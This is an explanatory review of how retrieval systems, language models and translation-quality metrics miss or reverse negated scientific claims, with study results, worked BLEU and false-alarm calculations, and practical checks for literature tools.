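*Coverage Under Contradiction* (Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested two newer embedding models on about 63,000 pairs of documents. An LLM had edited one document in each pair to reverse a single claim, for example by changing a statement that a child's white blood cell count will return to normal into one that the count often remains elevated. The search queries were ordinary topics with no added negation.

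Abrishamchian and colleagues conclude that BM25, a standard keyword method, distinguishes original from edited versions much better than the embedding models Qwen3 and Jina do. BM25 scored the original higher in 68.8% of pairs, and in 84% of those with the smallest edits. Qwen3 did so in 56.0% of pairs and Jina in 52.2%, both close to the 50% expected by chance.

That conclusion is true of the scores, but it doesn't mean that keyword search can identify negation. BM25 counts matching words, giving each match slightly less weight in longer documents. Adding "not" or removing a query word can therefore lower a document's score, regardless of how the edit affects the meaning. In NevIR, where the question determines which document is correct, keyword search got only 2% of the pairs right. The two results are consistent if keyword scores change when the text is edited but don't reflect which version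 answers the question.

The test pairs are also imperfect. Two people checked 120 of them. One judged that the new claim contradicted the original in 90% of cases, and the other in 78%. They disagreed more about whether the edited document had stopped supporting the original claim (88% and 58%). Flawed pairs would pull the scores towards 50%, but the embedding models scored so low that flawed pairs are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

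### Looking for papers that disagree

A careful reader may want to search for contrary evidence. *Negation is Not Semantic* (Sahoo, Sasidharan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that GE HealthCare built for this task. The researchers developed it on 188 scientific claims and a collection of 5,183 abstracts, and measured its mean reciprocal rank, which gives 1 point if the first result is correct, 1/2 if the first correct result is second, and so on.

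One version generated 25 negative forms of each query, such as "no effect of" and "fails to show", and ran them all through vector search. It scored 0.988 at finding supporting papers but only 0.023 at finding contradicting ones. Sahoo and colleagues think a poorly calibrated scoring formula was partly to blame for the failure of the negative wording.

A much simpler step worked better. The system discarded every sentence without a standard clinical negation phrase, and a small model then checked whether any remaining sentence contradicted the claim. With this filter, vector search scored 0.766 on contradictions and keyword search 0.750, so the filter mattered far more than the choice of search method. However, the filter misses contradictions that contain no negation phrase, such as a paper reporting that blood pressure decreased when the claim says it increased.

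The system performed much worse on a realistic collection. In 2025 it took part in BioGen, a biomedical task at TREC, an annual evaluation of search systems run by the US standards agency NIST. Given a sentence from an answer, each system had to search PubMed, a database of some 30 million records, for papers that supported or contradicted it. An LLM judged the results, and F1 scores combined the share of a system's papers that were correct with the share of all correct papers it found. The best F1 was about 68 out of 100 for supporting papers but under 16 for contradicting ones.

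Human assessors also checked eight of the systems. Three of them found no genuine contradictions. Even for the best system, only 8.3% of the papers it offered as contradictions really were. Contradicting papers are rarer than supporting ones, so some of the gap would remain even if the systems handled negation perfectly. Still, an empty list of contradicting papers from such a system is very weak evidence that none exist.

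### Repeating the answer when the question changes

Retrieving the right passage doesn't guarantee the right answer. Earlier researchers noticed a version of this problem in BERT, an early language model. *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (Rezaei and Blanco, 2025) reports that BERT completed both "A beagle is a type of" and "A beagle is not a type of" with "dog".

Newer models make similar mistakes. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked eight models questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" If a model answered correctly, they examined its answer to "What is not the capital of Spain?", for which any city except Madrid would be correct. The questions came from six existing collections covering facts, logical puzzles and images, and the negated versions used "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means".

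The models repeated the original answer in 37% to 71% of cases. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 52% and Claude Sonnet 5 in 40%. When the answer changed, the new one was almost always of the right kind, such as another city, so the models were not simply confused by the question. Models repeated an answer more often when they had originally given it with high confidence.

Yoon and colleagues traced what happens inside four of the open models when the negation works. Three changes occur together:

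1. Parts of the network that retrieve the original answer ("Madrid") become less active.
2. Other parts strengthen information about the kind of answer required (a city).
3. A third group raises the score of a favourite answer of that kind ("Paris").

The model weakens the original answer and strengthens a default answer, which stays much the same whatever the original was. This fails if the original answer is too strong to suppress or is itself the default. The model doesn't appear to work out which answer to exclude and then choose from the rest.

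Measurements of failed cases support this account. In one important component of Gemma 3-12B, the share of attention on the words that point to the answer fell from 36% to 9% when the model handled the negation correctly, but only from 38% to 17% when it failed to, so the "not" had an effect in both cases. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) similarly found that models respond internally to negation even when their output is wrong.

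The weakness also seems fixable. Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma 3-12B to make a larger correction when its original answer was more confident. The share of answers that changed under negation rose from 58% to 97% on the kind of question used in training and from 47% to 85% on other kinds, with little effect on the model's general abilities.

Failure rates on questions like "What is not the capital of Spain?" shouldn't be taken as error rates for questions about research. That is a strange question with thousands of correct answers, and a person might assume it contained a typo. A researcher is more likely to ask which of five trials found no benefit, a question whose correct answers are on the page.

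*Semantic Inversion, Identical Replies* (Kim, Koo and Lim, 2025) came closer to that situation by giving models a passage containing the answer. One passage says that Jimi Hendrix set fire to his guitar at a 1967 festival. When asked who did not set fire to his guitar there, a Mistral model answered "Jimi Hendrix". Across four models and four question formats, the models answered the original question correctly and then gave the same answer to the negated question in 26% to 68% of all cases.

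The models in that study are old and mostly small, but some of the comparisons remain useful. A version of Qwen2.5 trained to reason at length before answering cut the rate from 47% to 17%. Instructing a model to break the question into steps sometimes raised the rate. All the models failed more often when the correct answer was a well-known person or thing, which agrees with the later finding about confidence. If this pattern extends to science, models would be most likely to miss a denial when the denied claim is well known.

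### Do larger models solve the problem?

Vrabcová, Kadlčík and colleagues (2025) report more encouraging results in *Towards the Roots of the Negation Problem*. They showed nine open models a short text and a statement, and asked whether the statement followed from the text. Each statement also had a negated version with the opposite answer. A model that handled negation perfectly would be equally accurate on both.

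Adding a negation lowered the accuracy of the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, by 28.0% on Wikipedia texts and 35.7% on photo captions. For the largest model, with 123 billion, the drops were 1.9% and 10.4%. Larger models generally handled negation better, but there were exceptions, including a 22-billion-parameter model that did worse on captions than a smaller one from the same company. The Wikipedia texts were longer and stated the relevant facts, while the captions required more common sense. The smaller drops on Wikipedia texts are reassuring for literature tools, which can supply a passage that states the finding. But the test covered only a "not" attached to the main verb, with no double negatives or sentences where it is hard to tell what the "not" applies to, and the paper gives conflicting accounts of whether language made a difference.

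The other two studies also found that larger models within a family repeat themselves less. In Kim and colleagues' multiple-choice tests, the largest Llama 3.1 model repeated its answers 37 percentage points less often than the smallest. In the tests by Yoon and colleagues, the repetition rate for Gemma 3 fell from 61% at 4 billion parameters to 37% at 27 billion. But the much newer GPT-5.6 Luna repeated itself more often than the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, so progress in general ability doesn't reliably remove the problem.

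The type of task explains much of the remaining disagreement. Vrabcová and colleagues asked models to judge a statement against a text, whereas the negated questions about Spain require a model to produce a new answer when a familiar one is also likely. A literature tool should therefore be more reliable at checking "This trial found no benefit" against the abstract than at listing, from memory, drugs that have no benefit.

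### Copying a negation and reasoning from it

Models do badly on these questions even though, as an earlier section described, they can translate negation almost perfectly in simple sentences. The two tasks require different things. To translate "No patient without the mutation responded to the drug", a translator has to reproduce both negatives in the new language but needn't work out anything about a particular patient.

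Suppose a doctor then asks whether a patient who responded has the mutation. The sentence entails that the patient does, but the reader has to work this out by seeing that a responder without the mutation would make the sentence false. If the doctor asks instead whether every patient with the mutation will respond, the answer can't be inferred from the sentence. Even with a perfect translation, the reader still has to work out both points.

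Models can also misstate null results. A model can correctly translate "The trial found no significant reduction in mortality" into five languages and still answer that the drug has no effect when someone asks whether it works.

Experiments on the models' internal workings are consistent with this distinction. Nguyen and colleagues could reverse a translation's meaning by adding or subtracting a direction that represents negation. Yoon and colleagues found a comparable direction in question answering, and removing it restored the original answer in up to 49% of cases. Models therefore represent negation in both tasks, but in question answering that representation must also outweigh a strong association between the question and its usual answer. This comparison explains how good translation and poor reasoning can coexist, but it doesn't measure the gap between them because the two studies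 used different sentences and scoring.

### Training on refutations and retractions

Models can also miss negation during training. Mayne and colleagues (2026) report in *Negation Neglect* that models trained on documents that label claims as false can learn to treat those claims as true.

Scientific publishing produces many documents of this kind. A refutation has to state the claim it rejects, often several times. A retraction notice, which withdraws a published paper, usually repeats the paper's title, which may itself state the finding. One possible reason for the effect is that, as with translation models and "not", training gives a model much more practice at reproducing the claim than at reproducing the few words that reject it.

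Adding refutations and retraction notices to a model's training data may therefore fail to correct a false claim, and could make the model more likely to repeat it. Developers would have to test this by asking the trained model about the claim, because including a correction in the data is little evidence that the model learned it. A literature tool can handle retractions more safely by storing each paper's status separately, checking it when a user asks a question, and excluding retracted papers before passing the rest to the LLM. Refutations are harder to handle this way because a paper contradicted by later studies usually keeps its normal status.

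### Whether cited papers support the answer

AI research assistants that cite sources seem to protect against all these errors, because readers can check the sources. The second BioGen task tested such citations. Systems answered biomedical questions in at most 250 words and cited PubMed papers for each sentence. An automatic evaluation then judged whether each cited paper supported its sentence, contradicted it or did neither.

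Sahoo and colleagues report that, on average across 50 submissions, 82.7% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to and 1.6% contradicted it. At that contradiction rate, a system that gives 14 citations per answer would produce about one contradicting citation every four or five answers. In the best systems, more than 98% of citations supported their sentences.

The low contradiction rate is good news, but it relies on a software judge, and software that misreads a null result when writing an answer may misread it again when checking one. It could easily count a claim that a drug has no effect as supported when the cited trial was inconclusive.

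Answers with good citations could also be poor. The GE HealthCare system had a support rate of 95.4% and no detected contradictions. Yet human assessors accepted its answers to only 24 of 30 questions, the lowest of the 17 submissions they rated. The average was nearly 29. Sahoo and colleagues also warn that an LLM may write an answer from what it learned in training and then pick citations that agree with that answer.

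The team ran out of time to connect its system's search for contradicting papers to the part that wrote the answers, so the LLM received only abstracts that the system had selected as supporting evidence. An answer written this way can cite every paper accurately and still leave out the trials that found the opposite.

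## Detecting a reversed claim

Software can look for reversed claims by scoring the quality of a whole translation or summary, or by comparing each claim with its source. Developers rely heavily on scores, which let them rank many systems quickly. But the most common scores barely change when a sentence's meaning is reversed.

### Why a missing "not" scores well

BLEU, introduced in 2002, counts the strings of words that a translation shares with a human translation of the same text (the reference). *JP-TL-Bench* (2026) notes that BLEU remains widely used, although the organizers of a 2022 comparison concluded that scores based on matching words agree poorly with human ratings and recommended no longer relying on them.

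To calculate BLEU, the software takes every string of one, two, three and four words in the translation and finds the share of each length that also occurs in the reference. These shares are p₁ to p₄. If the translation has c words and the reference has a larger number r, a length penalty of e^(1 − r/c) lowers the score:

BLEU = 100 × length penalty × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^¼

Suppose the reference is "The drug did not reduce mortality in patients with severe disease", and a translation omits only the "not". All ten of the translation's words appear in the reference, as do eight of its nine pairs of consecutive words, six of its eight sequences of three and four of its seven sequences of four. The length penalty is e^(1 − 11/10), or 0.905, and the score is about 71. The table compares this translation with two others, ignoring capital letters.

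| Translation | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The drug did reduce mortality in patients with severe disease | 10/10 | 8/9 | 6/8 | 4/7 | 71 |
| The drug reduced mortality in patients with severe disease | 8/9 | 6/8 | 4/7 | 3/6 | 53 |
| Mortality among severely ill patients was not lowered by the drug | 5/11 | 1/10 | 0/9 | 0/8 | 0 |

The only correct translation scores zero, because one zero among the four shares makes their product zero. Developers often replace the zeros with small values, which is called smoothing. A common form raises the correct translation's score to about 9, still far below the scores of both reversed translations.

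BLEU works better as an average over many sentences, because accidents of wording partly cancel out, but averaging also hides reversals. Hossain and colleagues found negation in only 9.6% to 20% of the source sentences in the WMT competition texts, compared with 23% to 30% in online reviews, books and conversations. A system that reversed one in 20 of the negated sentences in the WMT texts would therefore spoil at most 1% of all the sentences, and its average score would hardly change. Hossain and colleagues also found BLEU less suited than two other word-matching scores to judging translations that contain negation.

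### Scores learned from human ratings

COMET, the best-known newer score, compares meanings instead of strings of words. It converts the source, the translation and the reference into vectors, and a small network turns these into a single number. The network learns from translations that people have rated (*SSA-COMET*, 2025). BLEURT is similar but uses only the translation and the reference. COMET-QE and COMET-Kiwi need no reference, so a literature tool could use them on a new paper that nobody has translated by hand.

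Learned scores predict overall ratings much better than BLEU does. According to *Remedy-R* (2025), their agreement with human raters is sometimes "superhuman". But a score can predict average ratings very well and still change too little when one word is missing, especially if few of the rated translations contained a reversal.

*DEMETR* (Karpinska, Raj and colleagues, 2022) took sound English translations from ten languages, introduced one error into each, and checked whether 14 translation-quality scores went down. The test has about 31,000 examples and 35 kinds of change. The critical errors include negations, antonyms, wrong names, wrong numbers and missing subjects.

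| Score | Compares the translation with | Critical errors that lowered the score |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Reference | 80.3% |
| BLEURT-20 | Reference | 98.8% |
| COMET | Source and reference | 96.2% |
| COMET-QE | Source | 84.5% |
| PRISM-QE | Source | 96.7% |

For negation alone, COMET was right 99.4% of the time and COMET-QE 83.7%. Most of these test items add a negation, as when "recommended" becomes "didn't recommend", because few of the original sentences had one to remove. Translation models more often drop a negation than add one, so the test is less informative about the errors readers are likely to see.

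The percentages also overstate how useful the scores would be as detectors. In the test, each damaged translation competes with an otherwise identical correct one. A reader has only one translation and has to decide whether its score is suspiciously low, so the size of the drop matters. Karpinska and colleagues measured it relative to the drop for an empty translation:

sensitivity = (score of the good translation − score of the damaged one) / (score of the good translation − score of an empty one)

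COMET-QE had a sensitivity of 0.16 to a negation and between 0.46 and 0.72 to a repeated word. A translation ending in "duty free free" therefore lost at least twice as many points as one that stated the opposite of the source. A tool that flagged low scores would catch the repeated word before the reversed claim.

Retraining a metric can make it more sensitive to reversed meaning. Anschütz, Lozano and Groh (2023), in *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*, show a sentence that negated the reference but still received 0.67 from BLEURT-20, on a scale that runs roughly from 0 to 1. They collected about 69,000 sentence pairs, half paraphrases and half contradictions, and used most of them to retrain a very small version of BLEURT. The retrained version's sensitivity to DEMETR's negations was 0.93, compared with 0.15 for BLEURT-20, and its sensitivity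 to antonyms was 0.38, compared with 0.09.

The retrained score was barely sensitive to shuffled words, though (0.05, compared with 0.46 for BLEURT-20). The small starting model may be the cause, since it was already unaffected by swapped words before retraining. A tool could run a negation-aware score alongside a general one, but the negation-aware score would still need a reference, which is the main obstacle to using it on newly translated papers.

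### Antonyms and swapped words in the ACES test

Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou (2022), in *ACES*, built a broader test, with 36,476 examples in 146 language pairs. Each example has a source, a reference, a good translation and an incorrect one. A scoring method gets a result between −1 and 1:

τ = (correct choices − wrong choices) / (correct choices + wrong choices)

A tie counts as a wrong choice. ACES has no category for an added or dropped "not", but several of its categories contain other kinds of reversal.

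Antonyms belong to a group of test examples called real-world knowledge. In one example, the reference is "I hated every bit of school!", the good translation has "loathed" and the incorrect one has "loved". Each differs from the reference by one word, so BLEU gives them the same score. Across the group, BLEU's result was −0.768, meaning it chose the good translation about 12% of the time. COMET-22 reached 0.574, or about 79%. The group also tests general knowledge and whether "dog" may become "pet", so neither figure measures antonym detection alone.

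Rearranged words were even harder to detect. In one item, a man spoke in Oslo in 1932 and in Zurich in 1936, and the incorrect translation swaps the cities. Scores that use a reference averaged 0.05 on these items, barely better than guessing, and those that use only the source averaged 0.23. The incorrect translation contains nearly all the reference's words, and that overlap still raises the learned scores. The same weakness would affect the scoring of "Protein B inhibits protein A" when the paper's finding is that A inhibits B.

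Amrhein and colleagues concluded that metrics should rely more on the source. Some newer ones do, but the reference still has more influence on their scores. *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (2026) corrupted either the source or the reference in 6,902 examples and measured the change in score. COMET's scores changed little when the source was corrupted. Scores from XCOMET-XXL, a larger related metric that also marks the words it classifies as errors, changed strongly in both conditions, but the reference had the larger effect in 96% of cases. If a reference were missing a "not", such a metric would probably score a translation with the same mistake above a correct one.

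Scores computed without a reference translation can also fail. *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (2024) replaced translations with empty lines, and COMET-Kiwi scored the empty line higher than a real system's translation in 1.45% of German-to-English cases. Learned scores also perform poorly on under-represented African languages, according to *SSA-COMET*, and readers of research in those languages have few other ways to check a translation.

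In their study of negation, Nguyen and colleagues dealt with this weakness by using COMET, COMET-Kiwi and a character-matching score only to measure general quality. They found no substantial difference in quality between affirmative and negated sentences.

### Classifiers for critical errors

A critical error is a translation error that changes the meaning enough to mislead or harm the reader. A critical-error classifier takes a source sentence and its translation and labels the pair "error" or "no error". It doesn't need a reference translation, so a tool could run it on every sentence of a new paper.

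*Towards Reliable Machine Translation* (Chopra, Sparrenberg and Sifa, 2026) tested such classifiers on English sentences translated into German. *How Small Can You Go* (Chopra, Sparrenberg and colleagues, 2025) ran the same tests on models small enough for a laptop. Both used three collections. In WMT-21, 30% of the 1,000 test pairs contain a critical error, and in WMT-22, 5.5% of 17,280 do. SynCED-EnDe 2025, which combines deliberately altered translations with manual checks, has 1,000 test pairs, half of them with errors.

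The main measure is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect labels and about 0 for guessing. With TP for errors found, FN for errors missed, FP for false alarms and TN for good translations correctly passed, it is:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

| Classifier | WMT-21 | WMT-22 | SynCED-EnDe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, instructions only | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
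| GPT-4o-mini, instructions only | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o-mini, after training | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| XLM-R-large, after training | 0.46 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Qwen 3-1.7B, after training | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.88 |
| Gemma 3-1B, after training | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.77 |

With the same instructions, GPT-4o scored 0.33 on WMT-21 and 0.95 on SynCED-EnDe. The 2026 paper attributes the difference to clearer labels and stronger cues in SynCED-EnDe and subtler changes of meaning in WMT-21. Deliberately altered sentences are probably easier to catch than translation systems' own mistakes, so a developer who tests a detector only by deleting "not" from good translations may overestimate how well it works.

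The trained GPT-4o-mini scored 0.51 on WMT-21, and the paper's other figures imply that it found about 195 of the 300 errors and wrongly flagged about 105 of the 700 good translations. On WMT-22, if misses and false alarms were about equally common, it found roughly nine in ten errors and wrongly flagged about one in 200 good translations.

Training on the task made a large difference on WMT-22. XLM-R-large, an older kind of model that doesn't generate text, scored 0.87 after training, well above GPT-4o with instructions alone. But the researchers trained and tested on different parts of the same collections, so a classifier trained on what WMT-22's annotators counted as errors may do worse on a Chinese trial report translated into English.

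Other ways of improving the models had mixed results. Giving GPT-4o-mini eight worked examples lowered its score on WMT-22 from 0.43 to 0.37. Taking the majority vote of three answers generally made the larger models' results more stable. Neither paper tested the leading models of late 2026, which may need less help.

Among the small models, Gemma 3-1B took 0.4 seconds per sentence on a laptop. At that speed, it could check a 300-sentence paper in two minutes without sending an unpublished manuscript to an outside company. The 2025 paper also reports that the model had an F1 score of 0.98 for errors on SynCED-EnDe. F1 combines the share of errors found with the share of alarms that are correct. On a balanced test, an F1 score that high is incompatible with an MCC of 0.77, so it is safer to rely on the lower figure.

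Neither paper gives a separate result for reversals. The 2025 paper's definition of a critical error covers omissions, invented content, wrong names and numbers, and negation flips, so a classifier could reach a high MCC by detecting the other types and still miss many of the flips.

### Checking a summary by entailment

In an entailment check, a model compares one sentence from the summary with a passage from the source and estimates the probability of each of the three relations described earlier: supported, contradicted and unsupported. The check takes little enough compute to run on every sentence, and unlike general quality scores, it has a separate category for contradictions.

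This method handles null results poorly, because it classifies a change from "no significant difference" to "no effect" as unsupported, not as a contradiction. A tool that warns readers only about contradictions will therefore miss the error. Warning about everything unsupported would catch it, but would also flag many true statements that aren't in the source.

Long papers cause a different problem because many checkers split the source into sentences, compare each with the claim, and keep the best match. For example, an introduction might include the sentence "Earlier studies suggested that the drug reduced mortality." That sentence would appear to support a summary that reverses the new trial's finding, even though the results section contradicts the summary. A safer checker would compare the claim only with sentences that report the study's own findings, and would show both the strongest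 support and the strongest contradiction.

The checker also has to handle negation correctly. When Vrabcová and colleagues tested models on essentially this task, smaller models generally handled negation worse. Developers tend to choose small models for entailment checks because they are cheap, so a tool may be using the kind of model most likely to miss a "not". The share of sentences the model marks as contradicted doesn't measure how many contradictions it missed.

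Checking a summary against an English translation of the paper can't reveal errors that the translation already contains. Comparing the summary directly with a Japanese original requires a model that can judge whether a text in one language entails a text in another, and accuracy measured on pairs of English texts may not apply to that task.

### Asking both texts the same question

A question-based check turns a claim in the summary into a question and has a model answer it twice, once from the summary and once from the source. If the answers differ, the check gives a warning. For the drug trial, the question might be "How did the drug affect mortality compared with placebo?"

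The wording of the question decides what the check can find. "By how much did the drug reduce mortality?" assumes that mortality fell, and a model may reply with whatever number it finds in each text. "Did the drug reduce mortality?" gets a "no" from an inconclusive trial and also from one that ruled out any worthwhile benefit. Fixed answers for each outcome avoid both problems:

- higher with the treatment
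- lower with the treatment
- no reliable difference found
- a meaningful difference ruled out
- not reported

If a translation or summary turns a null result into proof of no effect, the answer changes from the third of these options to the fourth. The check also has to cover every main result, which Kleidermacher and Zou's quiz on translated papers was not required to do.

The model that answers the questions can also miss a negation when the usual answer is familiar, as in Yoon and colleagues' tests. If it has learned from many other papers that a drug works, it may report a benefit from both texts even when one states that there was none. Naming the outcome in the question and supplying the passage should reduce this risk. A developer can measure the remaining risk by reversing some passages and checking whether the answers change.

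### Comparing two translations

A tool can translate the paper with two unrelated systems and have a model list the claims on which the translations disagree. If each system reversed 1% of claims and their errors were independent, both would reverse the same claim only once in 10,000.

Different systems' errors aren't fully independent, because the systems are trained on overlapping texts and the same sentences are difficult for them. In the audit of Pali scripture, the models seldom failed on the same passages, but two models from different companies turned the same speaker's virtues into vices. Comparing those two translations would have shown agreement and missed the error.

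Nguyen and colleagues' experiment on reversing translations partially tests the comparison step. An LLM judge saw the source and two translations without knowing which one the researchers had altered. It reported the polarity of the main clause in each and whether the rest of the meaning was the same. Human evaluators assessed the same 1,728 pairs.

The published figures imply that the humans accepted about 1,528 of the altered translations as clean reversals. The judge recognized all but three of these, so a capable LLM seems very good at noticing an inserted or deleted negation when it sees both versions. But the judge also accepted 106 of the roughly 200 translations that the humans rejected. Despite this weakness, overall agreement was 93.7% because successful reversals made up nearly nine-tenths of the sample.

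The 106 cases can't be used to estimate the false-alarm rate in ordinary use. The humans may have rejected some of them because other content had changed, rather than because the polarity was the same. To measure false alarms, researchers would have to give the judge many pairs of correct translations that differ only in wording, such as "unclear" and "not clear".

When two translations disagree, the disagreement doesn't show which one is wrong. A third translation can break the tie, but the majority would be wrong if two of the systems had the same bias. Someone still has to check the translations against the original sentence.

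### Translating back

Back-translation means translating a translated text back into its original language and comparing the result with the original. If a German paper contains the sentence *Das Medikament senkte die Sterblichkeit nicht* ("The drug did not lower mortality") and the English version omits the negation, the new German sentence will probably lack *nicht*, and the comparison will reveal the missing word.

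Back-translation suits authors better than readers who don't know the paper's original language. A French mathematician who has to supply arXiv with an English version can translate it back into French and look for changes. An English speaker checking a translation of a Japanese paper would have to compare two Japanese texts, or leave the comparison to software.

A back-translation can match the original even when the translation is wrong, because translating the text back may repair the error. Suppose a German trial reports that a vaccine prevented no infections, and the English version reads "The vaccine failed to prevent no infections." Read literally, this suggests that it did prevent some. A system translating it back may drop the extra negative and reproduce the original German claim. Fluent models tend to produce probable sentences, so they are likely to correct an odd one without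 warning.

Ambiguity can hide an error from back-translation even when both translations are word for word. In the earlier example, "did not reduce pain and swelling" meant that the drug reduced at most one of them, while the literal Russian translation meant that it reduced neither. Translating the Russian back produces the original English sentence, so the two English versions match even though the Russian reports a different finding. Similarly, if "significant" becomes *bedeutend* instead of *signifikant* in German, translating it back can restore "significant" and hide the error.

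The return step of back-translation can also reverse a claim that was translated correctly. If both directions reverse claims equally often, about half of the warnings will come from the return step. Back-translation is therefore best used to find sentences to inspect, and a clean result is only weak evidence that the translation is right. Using a different system for the return step avoids some shared mistakes but doesn't resolve ambiguous wording.

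### Why most alarms can be false

Reversals are probably rare, and this limits what even a good detector can do. Suppose a tool checks 10,000 claims, of which 1% are reversed. The detector has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that it flags 90% of the reversed claims, and it also flags 5% of the correct ones:

- reversed claims flagged: 100 × 0.90 = 90
- correct claims flagged: 9,900 × 0.05 = 495
- all claims flagged: 90 + 495 = 585

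Only 90 of the 585 alarms, or 15%, are real. With s for sensitivity, f for the false-alarm rate and p for the share of claims that are reversed, the general formula is:

share of alarms that are real = s × p / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

The trained GPT-4o-mini's results show how much the answer depends on the detector. This calculation assumes that it finds reversals as often as other critical errors, which nobody has established:

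| Detector | Reversed claims found, of 100 | False alarms among 9,900 correct claims | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| GPT-4o-mini, as on WMT-21 | about 65 | about 1,485 | about 4% |
| GPT-4o-mini, as on WMT-22 | about 91 | about 50 | about 64% |

The share of alarms that are real also falls as reversals become rarer. In the Pali audit, polarity errors made up at least 0.3% of the translations. At 0.3%, the example detector would produce about 526 alarms, of which 27 would be real. If a developer tested it on equal numbers of good and bad translations, 95% of its alarms would be correct, so the test wouldn't reveal this problem.

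A detector whose flags are mostly false alarms can still save work. In the 1% example, only ten of the 9,415 claims it passes are reversed, or about one in 940, compared with one in 100 among all the claims. If a bilingual reader needs two minutes per claim, checking the 585 flagged claims takes about 20 hours, while checking all 10,000 takes more than 330 hours.

Running a second detector with the same accuracy on the 585 flagged claims would cut the list to about 106, of which 81 would be real reversals. However, the two detectors together would miss 19 reversals instead of ten. These figures also depend on the detectors making unrelated mistakes. Two prompts to the same LLM would probably fail on many of the same sentences, so it might be better to pair an entailment check with a rule-based check of the numbers.

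### What readers and tool builders can do

When a tool translates or summarizes a paper, it can store the location of each original passage and display the passage next to the claim. It should show the original language as well as any translation, since an English passage may already contain the error. A reader who knows no German can still paste the sentence into another system or learn to look for *nicht* and *kein*. Negation is much harder to spot in Turkish, where it is part of the verb.

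No published experiment seems to have measured how many reversed claims readers catch when the source is beside them. There is better evidence that readers need help, since Balk and colleagues found that readers' confidence in a translation was a poor guide to their accuracy. A tool should therefore show the original even when the reader doesn't suspect an error.

To check the direction of each main result, the reader or the software can write down what the study compared, which group had the higher value, and whether the confidence interval is consistent with an effect in either direction. It is if the interval includes 1 for a ratio or 0 for a difference.

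A lost "not" doesn't change the reported numbers, so readers can use them to check a claim. In the breast cancer trial discussed earlier, the interval for the hazard ratio ran from 0.74 to 1.14. A summary claiming that treatment A delayed progression more than comparator B conflicts with those figures, whatever language the paper was written in. For some results, readers also need to check whether a high value is good or bad, because a translation can reverse the note that explains this. The abstract, results and conclusion should also agree, and a contradiction between them is a good reason to return to the original.

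This step follows from how researchers report results, but it hasn't been tested directly on reversed translations. It can't help with papers that state their findings only in words, and it requires the full text if the abstract omits the interval.

Asking a model to be accurate is a poor substitute for checking its summary against the paper, since such requests increased overgeneralization in Peters and Chin-Yee's tests. Asking for specific facts, such as the outcome, direction and interval, at least gives the reader something to compare with the paper.

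**Doubtful cases should go to someone who knows the language.** More evidence supports this step than the other two. The human checker in the Pali audit caught errors that the automatic steps had missed, and Todhunter-Brown and colleagues managed to recheck a sample of translated data in a real review. Neither study measured how often a human reviewer overlooks a reversal.

General ratings of translations are unreliable, so a reviewer should get a specific task, such as reading the original sentence and stating which group had lower mortality. Hiding the English version until the reviewer has answered prevents a fluent but reversed translation from influencing the reading.

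Claims that a detector does not flag may also deserve review. If the conclusion about whether a treatment works depends on a single foreign-language trial, reading the trial's main result in the original takes only a few minutes. The lack of a flag is a weak reason to skip that check if the detector misses one reversal in ten.

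## How a reversed claim spreads and what it does to evidence

A reversed claim can spread beyond the text where the error happened. A program may summarize a faulty translation, a researcher may remember the summary, and a review may include what the researcher remembered. Each step can also add new errors.

### The chance of ending up reversed

Suppose step i reverses a claim with probability pᵢ, regardless of what happens at the other steps. Give the claim a value of +1 while it agrees with the paper and −1 while it states the opposite. Each reversal multiplies the value by −1, so on average step i multiplies it by

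(1 − pᵢ) × 1 + pᵢ × (−1) = 1 − 2pᵢ

After n steps, the average value is the product of these factors. It also equals the chance that the claim is correct minus the chance that it is reversed, which gives

P(reversed) = [1 − (1 − 2p₁)(1 − 2p₂) … (1 − 2pₙ)] / 2

If translation reverses 5% of claims and summarizing reverses 2%, then (1 − 0.90 × 0.96) / 2, or 6.8%, of claims end up reversed. Adding the two rates would give 7%, because the sum counts the 0.1% of claims that both steps reverse as two errors each, even though the second reversal makes them correct again.

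These rates are illustrative because nobody has measured how often a working literature tool reverses claims. With ten steps at 2% each, the formula gives a 16.8% chance that the final text reverses the original claim. In a very long chain that chance approaches 50%, and at 50% the final text gives no information about what the paper found.

In practice, translation and summary errors tend to fall on the same difficult sentences, so they are not independent. If the summary step reversed only claims that the translation had already reversed, it would correct some of the translation's errors, and only 3% of claims would end up wrong.

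Models are also more likely to drop a negation than to add one, by a factor of about eight in Tang and colleagues' tests, so a chain of translations or summaries would turn negative findings into positive ones far more often than the reverse. Suppose each step drops the negation from 2% of negated claims and adds one to 0.25% of affirmative claims. After very many steps, about 89% of claims would be affirmative, whatever the papers originally stated.

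The formula also allows only two versions of a claim, but a null result can become "no effect" at one step, and no simple error at a later step will turn it back into "no reliable difference found". However, a summarizer that reads the whole translated paper may recover the correct result from a table.

### Texts that models rewrite again and again

In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, translate English texts into another language and back 100 times. The 450 texts were 100- to 200-word excerpts from book summaries, film scripts and news articles. After each round, another model split the English version into individual facts and checked what share the original supported.

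The damage depended heavily on the language. For news articles, the share of supported facts fell about five times as fast when the text was translated through Thai as when it was translated through French. German and Dutch also caused relatively little damage. Routes through several languages were much worse. When each round passed through French, Thai, Chinese and German in random order, the original supported only about 5% of the facts by the tenth round, after 50 translations.

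In one example, the vehicle that caused an accident became its victim, and a fine became compensation. The original news story reported that a lorry driver had to pay a fine because slabs fell off the lorry and wrecked a passing car. After two rounds through Thai, Llama's version was still roughly right. By the tenth round, a bus was paying the fine for a fallen rock. By the fiftieth, the rock had hit the bus, and the bus was receiving compensation. Mohamed and colleagues didn't count reversals separately, so the scores don't show how much of the lost accuracy came from them.

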